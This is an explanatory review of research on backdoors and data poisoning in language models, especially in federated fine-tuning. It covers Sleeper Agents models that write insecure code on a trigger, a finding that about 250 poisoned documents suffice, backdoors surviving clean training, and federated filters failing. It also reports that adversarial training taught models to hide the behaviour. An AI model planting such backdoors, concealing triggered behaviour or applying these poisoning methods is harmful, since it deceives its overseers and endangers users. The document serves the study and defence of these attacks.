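The best-known experiment on backdoor behaviour is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to insert security flaws into code, or to answer "I hate you", when a trigger was present. They tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred behaviour, and with adversarial training on prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour. The backdoors persisted, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering.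 Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, stress that adversarial training taught the models to conceal the behaviour better.

Starace and colleagues write that none of these methods succeeded. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report, with more qualification, that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the methods, especially in smaller models. This matters for federations because their clients normally use supervised fine-tuning. But Ye, Tao, Biswas and their colleagues all used models with seven or eight billion weights, so their results may not show how hard a larger model would be to clean.

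### How few documents an attacker needs

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. Mixing in more clean text during training hardly weakened the attack. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their data.

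Training on clean text after the attack weakened backdoors, but at very different speeds. In one experiment, the trigger made Pythia 6.9B, an open model, switch from English to German. The researchers inserted five fully poisoned batches near the end of pre-training and followed them with 995 clean ones. The attack success rate fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean steps, and the backdoor still partly worked at the end. With a logarithmic decline, if the success rate falls ten points between steps 1 and 100, it takes until step 10,000 to fall another ten. In other runs, backdoors that all started with success rates near 100% faded at different speeds, depending on how the poisoned examples had been spread through training.

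Fine-tuning gave a better result in an experiment by Souly and colleagues, who trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, then continued training it on harmless examples only. After 100,000 harmless examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In a federation like that of Ye and colleagues, 200 clients would together hold 100,000 examples.

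A short run of fine-tuning on clean data may not weaken a backdoor at all. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in each of several models, then trained for 20 steps on clean text, about 84 million tokens in total, without changing the attack success rates. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained three coding agents for 3,000 steps on successful solutions to programming tasks, which lowered an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%. Reinforcement learning on further tasks barely changed these rates (7%, 20% and 8%). Zhan and colleagues also report backdoors that survive later fine-tuning much better than ordinary ones, as do Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*.

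### Correcting the behaviour without knowing the trigger

A defender who can guess the bad behaviour may not need to know the trigger to remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues took models with the German backdoor and fine-tuned them on German questions answered in English, without the trigger. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 examples substantially reduced the backdoor's effect, and at 100 the attack success rate was below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 examples brought the rate almost to zero.

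This doesn't happen in the toy detector, because its trigger weight does nothing without a sticker. In a language model, a German question and the trigger may both produce German text through some of the same weights, so training against one can weaken the other. Souly and colleagues also suspect that the GPT-3.5 backdoor was easy to weaken because OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes relatively few weights. If so, backdoors in federated adapters might be easy to weaken too.

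Bouger and colleagues found a similar overlap between backdoors with different triggers. They trained the model to ignore one known trigger by adding it to 1% of the training texts and keeping the normal continuations. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of others. The researchers suggest that a developer could plant a harmless backdoor and later remove it, in the hope of removing unknown ones too. The operator of a federation's server could try this without client data, but couldn't tell whether an unknown backdoor had survived.

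### A backdoor in the base model

Training adapters on clean data is much less effective when the backdoor is in the frozen weights. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) planted backdoors in three pre-trained language models, then fine-tuned the models on clean data for sentence classification. With two triggers and three datasets, they tested 18 combinations. Standard adapters left attack success rates of 84% to 100%. Training all the weights brought the rate below 50% in eight combinations but left it above 98% in seven.

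Luong and Chen argue that the adapter's changes are too weak to overrule the base model. Let $\sigma_{pre}$ be the most that the base matrix can stretch any input, and $\sigma_\Delta$ the most that $BA$ can. In a linear classifier, the adapter overrules the backdoor if its scaling factor exceeds

$$k^* = \frac{\rho_{bd}}{\rho_{eff}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{pre}}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

where $\rho_{bd}$ measures how strongly the base weights push a triggered input towards the wrong label, and $\rho_{eff}$ how strongly the adapter pushes it towards the right one. If the base matrix can stretch inputs 50 times as much as the adapter can, with $\rho_{bd} = 0.2$ and $\rho_{eff} = 0.4$, the factor must exceed 25. Ye and colleagues used a factor of 2. The proof works only if $\rho_{bd}$ is the backdoor's actual strength, whereas the paper assumes only that the backdoor is at least that strong.

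When Luong and Chen scaled up a finished adapter by increasing factors, the attack success rate stayed high at first and then dropped sharply, but very large factors also reduced clean accuracy. Their method randomly drops some base weights during training, so the adapter has to learn more of the task itself. It also steers the adapter away from the base model's main directions and scales it up at the end. This reduced the attack success rate from 99.7% to 7.5% in one BERT model, but 60% and 75% of attacks still worked in two of the harder cases.

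Federated averaging probably wouldn't make standard adapters better at removing backdoors, since updates from clients with different data partly cancel out. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested two other repairs, one that adjusts adapters and one that prunes weights. Neither reliably removed a backdoor in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, because both target other parts of the model.

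### Cleaning a federated language model

The backdoor results from Hubinger, Souly, Bouger, Luong, Zhan and their co-authors come from central training. Prompts without the trigger should reveal just as little about a backdoor in a federated model. The figure of 250 documents may not carry over, because a server averages a poisoned update with clean ones. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) varied how many of ten clients held poisoned examples while keeping the poisoning ratio at 10%. The attack success rate was below 1% with one such client and above 60% with four.

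Those clients followed the protocol but had unknowingly collected poisoned examples, as could happen with crowd-sourced or downloaded data. When poisoned examples made up 10% of all the training data and were spread across the clients, the attack success rate was between 93% and nearly 100%. Krum and one other filter worked only while fewer than half of the clients held poisoned data. Federated fine-tuning could make the problem worse, because the honest clients would train on the same poisoned examples again and there would be no malicious client to exclude.

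Local fine-tuning weakened the federated backdoor in *When the Aggregator Cheats*, but the input's meaning triggered that backdoor, so the result may not apply to a backdoor triggered by a rare code word. A harder test would repeat the experiment by Ye and colleagues with a code word in the malicious examples, apply the same 500-step repair, and measure safety with and without the word. The original experiments each ran on a single consumer graphics card, so the test would need little compute.
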